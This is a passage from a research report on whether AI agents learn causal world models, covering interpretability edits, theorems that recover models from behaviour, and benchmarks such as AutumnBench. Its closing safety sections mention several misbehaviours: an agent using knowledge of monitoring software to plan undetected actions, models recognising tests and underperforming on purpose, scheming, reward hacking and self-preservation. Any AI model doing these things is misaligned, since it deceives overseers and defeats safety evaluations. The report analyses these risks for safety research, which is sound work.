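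An agent might also infer a graph, use it to calculate a complete table, and then rely on the table. Edits made late in the episode would make it look as if this agent had never used a graph, so researchers should try editing at several points.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends comparing such edits with no edit, random edits and edits to the wrong target. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) questions whether even a successful edit is enough if researchers may use any non-linear translation between the network's state and their proposed variables. As with probes, a complicated translation could itself perform much of the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

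In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) edited a language model's internal activity during the random-walk task. They calculated the average difference in activity between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, then added it during new ring walks. This shifted the model's predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while control edits using random vectors or vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The edit was much less effective at making the model predict particular links that were missing from the text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers some structure and also looks up earlier pairs.

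They also copied activity from grid walks into ring walks, which transferred the preference for the grid almost completely. The copying worked best in the late layers, where the activity may already contain an answer the model had looked up. Because of this objection, which is original to this report, the added-difference experiment is the better evidence.

### Evidence from causal tasks and planning

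In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three symbols. One symbol stood for a cause, which was either plus or minus, and the other two stood for its effects. Each effect matched the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the alphabet. They shuffled the symbols so that position did not reveal which one was the cause. For one alphabet, they never trained the transformers to predict the cause from both effects.

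If an effect matches its cause with probability 0.8, one plus effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is plus, and two make them 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The networks also made this kind of inference in the alphabet where they had not been trained on it. They gave too little weight to two agreeing effects, but their predictions were far better than a random baseline.

Mohammadpour and Franke then found a direction in the networks' internal activity that tracked whether the evidence favoured plus or minus. Shifting the activity along this direction changed the predictions for both the cause and the unseen effect, in roughly the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. In the example, raising the probability of a plus cause to 90% should raise the probability of a plus effect to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The two predictions should change together in this way if the network bases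 both on a single belief.

However, the networks did not learn the direction of causation, because they saw only observations, which can't distinguish this fork from its Markov-equivalent chains. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge this limit.

*Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) studied systems much closer to those in the five-variable task. Butkus (2025) describes about 59,000 linear systems, each with ten weights that can take three values, the same numbers as in that task. A transformer learned to predict text that contained noisy results of interventions and answers to counterfactual questions. It could then answer counterfactual questions about systems for which it had seen only intervention results. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also decoded the causal system from the transformer's internal activity, and editing that activity changed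 the answers in predictable ways.

This is good evidence that a network can learn and use a causal model without any built-in notion of causality. But the transformer had already been trained on data from those systems, so it could have stored what it learned in its weights. A meta-trained agent has to learn a new system within one episode, and usually has to choose its own experiments.

*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) reports that transformers with ordinary next-token training did not learn to rely only on the causally relevant parts of their input, and that they failed outside the training distribution. According to Arpit's analysis, more data or larger models would not solve this. Transformers trained with a different method did generalise. This result is compatible with the earlier, more favourable one, since a network might have a usable causal model and still rely on other clues that stop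 working when the distribution changes.

The closest evidence from an agent trained on reward concerns planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They decoded concepts relevant to planning from the agent's internal activity, traced how its plans formed, and edited the plans to confirm that they affected its moves. The plans emerged during training together with the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. Reward alone can therefore produce internal plans that guide behaviour. But the rules of Sokoban are the same in every puzzle, so the agent could learn them throughout training and never had to infer a new causal system.

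None of these studies combines an agent trained on reward, a new causal graph in every episode, and edits to the graph in its memory. A study with all three would test the claims about the five-variable agent most directly.

Researchers could also avoid decoding. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes an inductive-bias probe, which repeatedly trains a model on small artificial datasets and examines how it extrapolates from them. A model that has learned a certain world model should favour functions that fit it. For a causal agent, this report suggests training copies on a few examples of a new question, such as whether holding B fixed would block A's effect on C. A copy that already organises its memory by arrows should extend the answer correctly to new systems, whereas one with an effect table would first have to learn to separate direct from indirect effects.

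### Is the distinction empty?

An agent that correctly predicts the result of every intervention, including every combination of interventions, seems to have a causal model by any useful definition, whatever its network looks like inside. The full set of predictions determines the arrows of the causal graph, and someone who needs only the predictions has no reason to care whether the agent stores them as arrows or in some other form.

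But no benchmark tests every intervention, so an agent can answer every question correctly and still be wrong about most of the interventions it wasn't tested on. With four visible variables, there are 14 ways to choose which ones to set while leaving at least one free. The five-variable quiz uses only the four that set a single variable, and it sets each variable to only one value. With 20 visible variables, there are more than a million ways to choose.

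Evidence from inside the agent helps predict those untested answers. If editing one arrow changes every tested answer that depends on it, the agent will probably combine arrows correctly in some untested cases too. If the edit changes only one answer, researchers have less reason to expect this. More varied tests would also help, because a small network can't store a million separate answers and would need a more compact way to produce them. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, researchers can extract a causal model from behaviour alone.

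## When success across many tasks does require a world model

Three recent papers prove that an agent that does well on enough tasks must have learned a model of its environment. In the proofs, an outside observer reconstructs the model from the agent's choices alone. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that "world model" is still a loose term for anything from a predictor of the next state to a full simulator. The three papers define it exactly, as either a causal graph with its probabilities or the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

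### Bets on a changed system

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that have to cope with distributional shifts, which are changes to the system after the agent has learned about it. In one example, a doctor who assesses patients' risk moves to a new ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't practise on the new patients first. To assess their risk well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

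The theorem is about an agent that makes a single decision, which earns a reward but doesn't affect the system. The system can change through local interventions, which fix, shift or flip a variable's value without regard to the other variables, or through random mixtures of these, and the agent is told what has changed. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward, including those it can't see.

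An example made up for this report shows how the reconstruction works. An agent bets on whether a tank is full and earns 1 point if it is right. The tank is full 80% of the time when a valve is open, which the agent knows but the observer does not. The observer tells the agent that a random device will open the valve with probability q and otherwise empty the tank. The tank will then be full with probability 0.8q, so the agent should bet on "full" once q exceeds 0.625. By trying many values of q, the observer finds that the bet changes at 0.625 and calculates that the tank is full with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 when the valve is open.

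In a second series of bets, the device either closes the valve or fills the tank. The bet now changes at q = 0.714, and the observer can calculate the 30% from this value. The two percentages differ, so the valve must affect the tank.

An agent that makes small mistakes reveals the model less exactly. If its bets can earn up to 0.04 points less on average than the best bets, the change in the first series can come anywhere between 0.6 and 0.65, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 77% to 83%. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to this loss, or regret, when it is small. Arrows with weak effects may be missing from the reconstructed graph.

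The theorem has rare exceptions. For example, a variable might change an outcome's spread but not its average. If the reward depends only on the average, this variable never affects the best decision, so the agent's decisions can't reveal it.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret after any such change. The main limitation of their work is that the agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable. They expect that an agent that copes with fewer interventions would still reveal part of the model, and that the theorem extends to agents whose actions affect the system, but they don't prove either.

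### Long goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. The agent sees the current state and acts repeatedly. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

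The agent may fall short of the best possible policy, but its failure rate δ limits by how much. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. This must hold for every goal up to depth n. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also choose its actions without randomness.

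Let p be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, and p̂ the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can always achieve

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses goals that offer two alternatives. Suppose that a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3. The agent succeeds if it first turns left and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it first turns right and the door then opens more than k times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is the more likely alternative. The door opens at most two times with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%, so the agent should turn right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that about three in ten pushes open the door. The agent must be able to get from any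 state to any other because it has to return to the door after each push.

For p = 0.3, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals | No failures beyond the unavoidable (δ = 0) | Half the best success rate (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Longer goals therefore provide much more information about the agent's world model, even if the agent often fails at them. At a depth of 2, the guarantee is almost useless. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to recover. If a push breaks the door with probability 0.001, the most likely result of 50 pushes is that it never breaks. An optimal agent then answers questions of this kind exactly as it would if the door were unbreakable.

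Real agents may be excellent at some goals and hopeless at others, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the reconstruction still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell with depth at about the rate in the formula. Good average performance across goals may therefore be enough in practice, although the test used only one small environment.

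A complete set of these probabilities may not determine the causal graph. Suppose that pressing a button moves a lever and lights a lamp in the same step. An agent can learn from the probabilities that both happen, but not whether the lever turns on the lamp. It could achieve every goal in this environment without knowing this, as long as none of its actions can hold the lever still. If someone else jammed the lever, however, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

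### One-step goals and the five-variable quiz

Richens and colleagues also studied myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve with their next action. They proved that the choices of an optimal myopic agent can't be used to bound any individual probability.

In another original example, two levers pay out with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 in one environment, and 0.9 and 0.8 in another. In both environments, an optimal one-step agent pulls the first lever when its goal is a payout and the second when its goal is to avoid one. An observer can work out from these choices which lever pays out more often, but can't work out either probability.

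The quiz in the five-variable task is similar, because the agent makes one choice and is rewarded at once. It only has to identify which variable will be highest, not by how much. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover the task. The agent has to choose its experiments before it knows the quiz question, it can't see the causal system directly, and it receives a numerical reward instead of achieving or missing a goal. The theorem also shows only that a myopic agent can be optimal without a model, not that myopic agents lack one.

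The bets on the tank were also one-step decisions, and they revealed exact probabilities because the observer could vary the odds. So the quiz's main weakness is that it has too few questions, not that each one involves only a single step. Its form is close to what Richens and Everitt require, since the agent is told about an intervention and its answer doesn't affect the system. But there are only four possible questions, and only 18 possible combinations of best answers to them.

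Designers could fix this by also offering a fixed reward, though neither paper proposes it. Suppose the quiz sets B to −5 and lets the agent choose between the value of C and the fixed reward. If the agent prefers C to a reward of 4 but a reward of 6 to C, it must expect C to be between 4 and 6. Varying the fixed reward for every variable in all four quizzes would reveal the agent's whole effect table.

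### Agents that choose at random or can't see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two alternatives always has at least half the success rate of the better one, but its choices don't show which is better. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The observer can then look at which alternative the agent chooses more often.

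The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that never randomises. With p = 0.3, a failure rate of 0.2 and goals of depth 201, the maximum error is 0.08 instead of 0.05. It still shrinks to zero as goal depth increases.

The second assumption is that the agent sees the current state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without this assumption, even for an agent to which all states look the same. Such an agent never knows whether it is standing in front of the door, but the goals have no time limit, so if it moves at random it will eventually push the door as many times as required. Only its first decision matters, which is the choice between the two alternatives, and for that it needs to know how often the door opens.

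Cifuentes points out that the result depends on how the goals are defined. The goals refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred only to what the agent sees, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. The result might also fail if agents got less credit for succeeding slowly. We can therefore infer little from it about how well an agent must understand hidden variables to navigate efficiently.

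His third result is probably the most useful for designing tests. The original proof uses goals that combine a huge number of alternative sequences, such as every order in which a door could open three times in ten pushes. Cifuentes shows that goals with two sequences are enough. The observer could ask the agent to choose between having the door open on the next push and having it stay shut for the next k pushes. If p = 0.3, the door is more likely to stay shut for three pushes (34%) than to open on the next one (30%), but less likely to stay shut for four (24%). The observer can infer from an optimal agent's choices for k = 3 and k = 4 that p is between 0.28 and 0.32.

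### What it means to contain a model

In all three papers, the agent only chooses between alternatives, and the observer turns its choices into probabilities. With ten pushes of the sticky door, the observer can ask about every k from 0 to 9. An optimal agent answers "more than k" three times and "at most k" seven times. An agent that had only memorised these ten answers would contain the door's probability to about the nearest tenth, but it might be unable to use it for any other goal.

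This objection is original to this report. It applies because the proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small set of goals. An agent that met their full assumption would be harder to dismiss. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store a separate answer to each one and would need some compact way to work them out.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) write that the agent's policy, the rule that determines its choices, encodes the model, but that this doesn't show that the agent plans with it or what the agent knows in a deeper sense. The paper's title in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models*, could suggest a stronger claim. "Contain" is more accurate than "need", since the proof recovers information from the agent's choices and doesn't show how the agent makes them.

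The agent also doesn't need a separate part that serves as the model. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* argues that for every program with separate parts for modelling and planning, there is an equally good program without that separation. If so, good performance alone can't show that an agent has these separate parts.

By this standard, an agent with an effect table in the five-variable task also contains the causal graph of the visible variables, because an observer could derive the graph from the table. The theorems therefore don't show whether the agent itself has derived it. The models they recover still count as world models in the broad sense introduced earlier.

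The theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers probabilities that predict what the environment will do, which is still more than some earlier results established. They point out that the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that a controller responds to each state in a fixed way. People often cite that theorem as proof that every good controller must model the system it controls, but a controller that always did the same thing would also qualify.

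They are also sceptical of tests that edit an agent's internal state. In their view, expecting good behaviour after such edits already assumes that the agent has a causal model, so the method may be circular. But researchers can edit a network without assuming the result. For example, editing the arrow from B to C, as proposed earlier, could reveal either a graph or an effect table.

If the agent does well in the real environment, the model the observer recovers has to be close to the truth. An agent with false beliefs may do badly, and then this guarantee no longer applies. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own beliefs if its choices are nearly optimal according to those beliefs. But that version can't prove that the agent has a world model, because it assumes one.

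### What benchmarks would have to change

Most causal benchmarks fall well short of the theorems' assumptions:

| The theorems assume | Causal benchmarks usually have |
|---|---|
| Good performance on every question | A good average |
| Many questions about one environment | One or a few questions about each of many environments |
| Changes to every relevant variable, or goals with many steps | A few interventions, or one type of goal |
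| As many attempts as the agent needs (with long goals) | Episodes of limited length |

The difference between an average and a guarantee matters most when an agent's mistakes have something in common. An agent that answers 95% of questions correctly on average might still get every question about one hidden variable wrong, in which case no observer could recover that variable's effects from its answers.

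Richens and Everitt's assumption about changes requires the agent to predict how a system it already knows will behave after an announced change, without further practice. Testing on held-out graphs doesn't meet this assumption either, because the agent can explore each new system.

Benchmark designers could get closer by asking more questions about each system. Because the agent is a program, they can save its memory after the exploration phase, make a thousand copies, and ask each copy a different question, so that all the answers come from the same experience. The questions could include changes to two variables at once, fixed payments, and choices between short sequences. This proposal is original to this report, and it would work for both the meta-trained agents discussed earlier and language models.

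Some designs already have parts of this. For example, Zhang and colleagues ask a frozen agent fixed questions, and Lampinen and colleagues set changing targets.

### Three kinds of question about 43 grid worlds

WorldTest is the broadest attempt to vary the question. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced and later revised the procedure in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. An agent explores an environment without reward and can reset it any number of times. The agent knows what kind of question will follow but not the question itself. It chooses when to move on to a test, which takes place in the same environment or an altered version.

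AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. In one of them, the player moves a probe around while a coloured bar gives a noisy estimate of the distance to the nearest hidden treasure. Others resemble board games, simple video games or natural processes such as plant growth. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses which of six patterns belongs in the hidden part of the last image.
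- In change detection, one rule changes during the test and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer but none for an early one.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

These tasks vary the question more than a one-step quiz does, and planning can take many steps. They still don't meet the theorems' conditions, because each world has only three questions, the agent explores anew before each one, and the scores are averages.

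Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025. The human reference scored 90.2%, while the best model, o3, scored 27.5%. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9%. It did best at planning (55.8%), followed by prediction (44.2%) and change detection (19.8%). It was the first model to score any points in two of the worlds, but no model had scored any points in 12 others.

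Warrier and colleagues set the human reference for each problem at the 80th percentile of scores from about 20 people, to represent someone who was making an effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, the reference score is full marks even if only five of the 20 people solved it. The gap between a typical participant and the models is therefore smaller than the reported gap.

The models attempted each problem only once because of the cost. If we treat every problem as pass or fail, Opus 4.6's score has a standard error of about four percentage points from chance alone. The wording of the prompt may also affect scores. Across four different prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 6% and 26% on a subset of 24 problems.

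### Reading an AutumnBench score

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* describes the test objective in its conference summary as "solvable only by an agent that has a correct world model". The paper's planning results don't support this. An agent with no memory that acted at random reached the planning goal 40% of the time when allowed 1,000 steps. It always succeeded in nine worlds and never did in 13.

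Opus 4.6's planning score of 55.8% should therefore not be compared with zero, and 40% is only an approximate baseline because the two agents may have taken very different numbers of steps. A separate planning score for the 13 worlds where random actions never worked would be better evidence of a world model. Masked-frame prediction has a simpler baseline of 17%, the chance of guessing correctly among six patterns.

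A low score also doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model. Warrier and colleagues built a reference agent with access to the actual program behind each world, and it scored significantly lower than the human reference on all three kinds of task. Its model was perfect, but it used simple methods to answer the questions, such as a search for plans limited to ten steps. The theorems show that good performance requires a model, which doesn't imply that an agent that performs badly has none. Richens and colleagues make the same point about agents that know their environment but plan poorly.

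How the agents explored may help explain why the models did badly. Resets made up 12.5% of people's actions, and waiting made up another 12.5%. The two together made up less than 7% of every model's actions. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as someone might to change one thing and compare the results. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use resets to test hypotheses, but acknowledge they haven't shown that this causes people's higher scores.

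Poor exploration probably explains only part of the models' low scores. Warrier and colleagues also measured the share of a world's rules that came into effect at least once while an agent explored, which was 92.5% for people and 78.4% for o3. Yet o3 earned little more than a quarter of the points. Seeing a rule take effect once may not be enough to identify it, especially in worlds that involve chance. In the test, the models also tended to stick to their original rules when new observations contradicted them.

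ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* points to a similar problem in a related test. It examined 160 attempts by the two language models at unfamiliar environments that require many steps. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. One of three common failures was what it calls "True Local Effect, False World Model". An agent with an effect table could fail in the same way.

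Developers have since released stronger models than any of those tested here, so these scores don't show what the best current models can do.

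## What benchmark scores can tell safety researchers about world models

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an accurate world model can work out good plans for any well-defined goal, including goals it was not trained to pursue, without further practice in the environment. Knowing how much an agent has learned about its environment would therefore help safety researchers forecast what it could plan, predict its behaviour in new conditions and check its model for errors. Some researchers also propose AI systems whose safety argument depends on an explicit world model.

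### Forecasting what an agent could plan

An agent that maintains a company's servers might learn how the monitoring software works. This knowledge would help it avoid false alarms, but it would also help it plan actions that the software would fail to detect.

A high score on a causal benchmark gives a lower bound on ability. An agent that earns 90% of the optimal reward on new systems can earn about that much on other systems from the same generator, and perhaps more with better instructions. The score doesn't establish which method the agent used. An agent can succeed at the five-variable task with only an effect table, so success there is little evidence that it could plan with combinations of interventions.

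A low score doesn't show what an agent could do under other conditions. If an agent fails in all of 50 new systems, its success rate is probably below 6%, because an agent with a higher rate would fail 50 times in a row less than 5% of the time. But this limit applies only to that agent with the same training, instructions and type of system. The *Alchemy* agent went from barely beating a random heuristic to nearly matching the ideal observer after its designers added a training task. A language model may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose.

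This is a problem for safety cases that argue from inability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aerospace used safety cases long before leading AI developers adopted them in their safety policies (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, relies on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) summarises DeepMind's argument that a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as who monitors it) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argues from Gemini's performance on the proxy tasks that it lacks at least one of these.

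*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on this case and lists objections that remain open. One is that a model with situational awareness could recognise the tests and adjust its behaviour. Another is that both inability claims rest on the same proxy method. This matters because tests that share a method can fail together. If two tests each miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 10% of the time if a single flaw in the method causes all the misses.

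*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) sets two conditions for arguing directly that a system can't carry out a manipulation attack. The system must have proper incentives to succeed, and the test scenarios must approximate its deployment. A reward can provide those incentives, but a quiz about five abstract variables doesn't come close to approximating deployment.

### The same model can serve opposite goals

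A benchmark score, high or low, measures only how well an agent pursues the goal set by the benchmark's reward or instructions. It doesn't show what the agent's own goals are, because an agent that has learned which variable will be highest could use the same effect table to pick the lowest.

Richens and colleagues describe how an agent's goal, world model and policy are related. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model, and their theorem derives the model from the policy and the goals. Behaviour alone may therefore leave both the goal and the model uncertain. For example, an agent that always opens the left-hand door may want coffee and expect to find it there, or want tea and expect to find tea there.

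Evidence about an agent's world model can help researchers work out its goals, but they also have to watch what it does. Even then, watching it in one environment may not be enough, because different goals can favour the same action there.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how well an observer can predict an agent's decisions in conditions where the observer has never seen it act. They assume that the agent has a world model that correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the original environment, and that the agent chooses whatever the model predicts to be best. The observer knows how each decision turned out in that environment but can't see the model.

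Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. The AI then treats patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

People whose blood pressure is naturally good may differ from the others in unrecorded ways, such as fitness, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it seems the obvious one. The new drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway. Treatment 1 will help all of them, and treatment 0 will help half, or 20% of all patients. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure, so treatment 1 could help anywhere from 40% to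 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 from 20% to 80%.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the records equally well:

| | Treatment 0 helps | Treatment 1 helps | The AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Observers can't tell from the records which model the AI has, so they can't predict its choice.

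They could predict it if good blood pressure had been more common. Suppose a share s of patients have it, and the success rates in this group are still 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. Treatment 1 will help at least a share s of all patients, while treatment 0 will help at most 0.5s + (1 − s). If s exceeds two thirds, treatment 1 will help more patients, so an AI that meets the assumptions will choose it. This calculation is original but follows from their first theorem. Behaviour after a change is easier to predict if the new condition was already common before it.

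Their other theorems show that observations from several environments help observers predict an agent's decisions by narrowing the possibilities. They also show that observers can't rule out any decision, however much data they have, if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, but not how, or if it pursues a goal with no known relation to the outcome they measure. Nor can observers tell from behaviour whether the agent's model implies that a decision is fair in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, which is a question at Pearl's counterfactual level.

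A causal benchmark can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing a change directly. Researchers need further assumptions to draw conclusions about changes it doesn't test. In the linear five-variable systems, for instance, the results of single interventions are enough to calculate the result of a double intervention, but this isn't true of systems in general. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that cope with every relevant change, and whose behavior therefore reveals their causal model.

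### Searching the web because of an irrelevant cue

An agent's behaviour can also depend on something irrelevant to its task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Tool Use* how this can happen when a language model learns to use tools through reinforcement learning. They trained a small model on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where it could run code. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a line resembling a web index entry, to every factual question. The reward depended only on the final answer.

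They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. DeepMath was the source of the training problems, while GSM8K is an easier set. These are the rates of web searches, with the rate without the cue in brackets:

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Line imitating a web index | 22.6% (2.7%) | 40.1% (0.9%) |
| Tag suggesting a reference | 9.5% (1.8%) | 21.3% (1.2%) |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 23.4% (1.7%) | 9.5% (0.0%) |

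The extra searches did not always affect the answers. The agent solved 53.4% of the DeepMath problems with the web-index line and 54.0% without it. Someone who looked only at its accuracy would probably have missed the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-tag cue indicated a factual question in training. When it did so 100%, 90% and 80% of the time, it raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 percentage points respectively. At 70% it had no effect, and at 60% and 50% its effect was about two points or less. This suggests a threshold near 80%, but they tested only one cue this way, with one model and one training run per condition.

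The shortcut was strongest when the agent had learned to use the tool well and the cue seemed related to it. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. Adding programming cues to the mathematics problems did not lead to a similar increase in unnecessary code, and adding them to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

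To remove the shortcut, they had another language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and deducted half a point for each unnecessary one. The agent then searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without the cue, and its accuracy did not fall. The method doesn't require telling the judge about the cue, so it might also work for cues that nobody has noticed. However, the agent may have learned never to search on mathematics problems. Testing it on factual questions with and without the cue would help show whether the cue still affected it.

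The study gives researchers reason not to treat success as a sign of understanding. The agent's shortcut appeared as it became more competent, so a rising score is not evidence that an agent has stopped using shortcuts. Many regularities in causal benchmarks also hold more than 80% of the time. For example, the numbering in the five-variable task apparently matches the causal order in every episode. Unlike the web-index line, this numbering also helps the agent earn reward, so training should encourage its use even more.

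### Inspecting an extracted model

Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do. An outside auditor could do this without access to the network's weights. The method works best for agents that are good at long tasks, and the researchers expect problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) to become important in these agents.

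Researchers can check such methods on small tasks where they know the true causal graph. Richens and Everitt, for example, tested theirs on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They compared the recovered graphs with the true ones and measured how the error rate depended on the quality of the agent's decisions.

Extracting a complete model of a realistic environment is much harder. The experiment by Richens and colleagues had 20 states and five actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions to estimate, although most of them never occurred in that environment. A system of 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ states. Richens and colleagues therefore call for extraction methods that scale better.

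A benchmark score can at most show that an agent has information worth extracting. Auditors also have to check whether the extracted model is accurate and whether the agent acts on it, which they can test, for example, by editing the agent's internal state. In *ACED*, many correct repairs came with wrong causal accounts, so success at a task can't replace these checks.

### Safety arguments that rest on a world model

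Some safety proposals rely on a world model. Richens and colleagues cite Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) for the idea of using an accurate model of the agent and its environment to verify that plans are safe. They also cite Bengio and colleagues (2025), who propose building passive oracles instead of agents. These oracles are essentially world models that people can consult.

Developers of such systems can test the model directly instead of inferring it from an agent's reward. A useful benchmark would compare the model's predictions with the results of real interventions, including combinations of interventions. High average accuracy would not be enough, because it can hide errors about rare events. Suppose a model is right about everything except a valve failure that happens once in 1,000 uses. It predicts 99.9% of outcomes correctly, but a plan that uses the valve 1,000 times has a 63%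 chance of at least one failure. Models extracted from agents are also likely to mispredict rare events.

Developers may also be unable to build an accurate model in time. Richens and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that agents trained without an explicit model will improve faster than people get better at modeling complex environments. They see extracting a world model from the agent as a possible solution.

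### Are small causal tasks too far from deployment?

The main argument for small tasks is that their designers know the right answer and control everything else. Yang and colleagues chose an artificial setting for this reason. They kept the questions the same and changed only the cue, so they could attribute the extra searches to the cue. The designer of a causal benchmark can similarly shuffle the variables, calculate an ideal learner's score or build matched controls. Nobody can do all of this with a real company's computer systems, because their full causal graph is unknown.

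More realistic tests are not necessarily more valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. A comparison with a do-nothing agent would have revealed this flaw, just as comparisons with random graphs and random actions revealed flaws in some causal benchmarks.

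The argument against small tasks is that they leave out much of what makes deployed systems dangerous or safe. An agent in a causal benchmark usually receives a short list of variables and knows which ones it can set, while a deployed agent has to work out which features of its surroundings matter, and people may react to what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks miss risks from new uses because test conditions differ from real ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a small change, removing one tool, reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

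Studies much closer to deployment than a five-variable quiz also have this problem. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and situational awareness. They asked whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real use. No study received a high rating for generalising. The reviewers call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The systems in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

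Uuk and colleagues found situational awareness especially hard to assess because the tests could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised facts. The evidence was slightly against this property, but more generous scoring could have changed the conclusion. They also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties.

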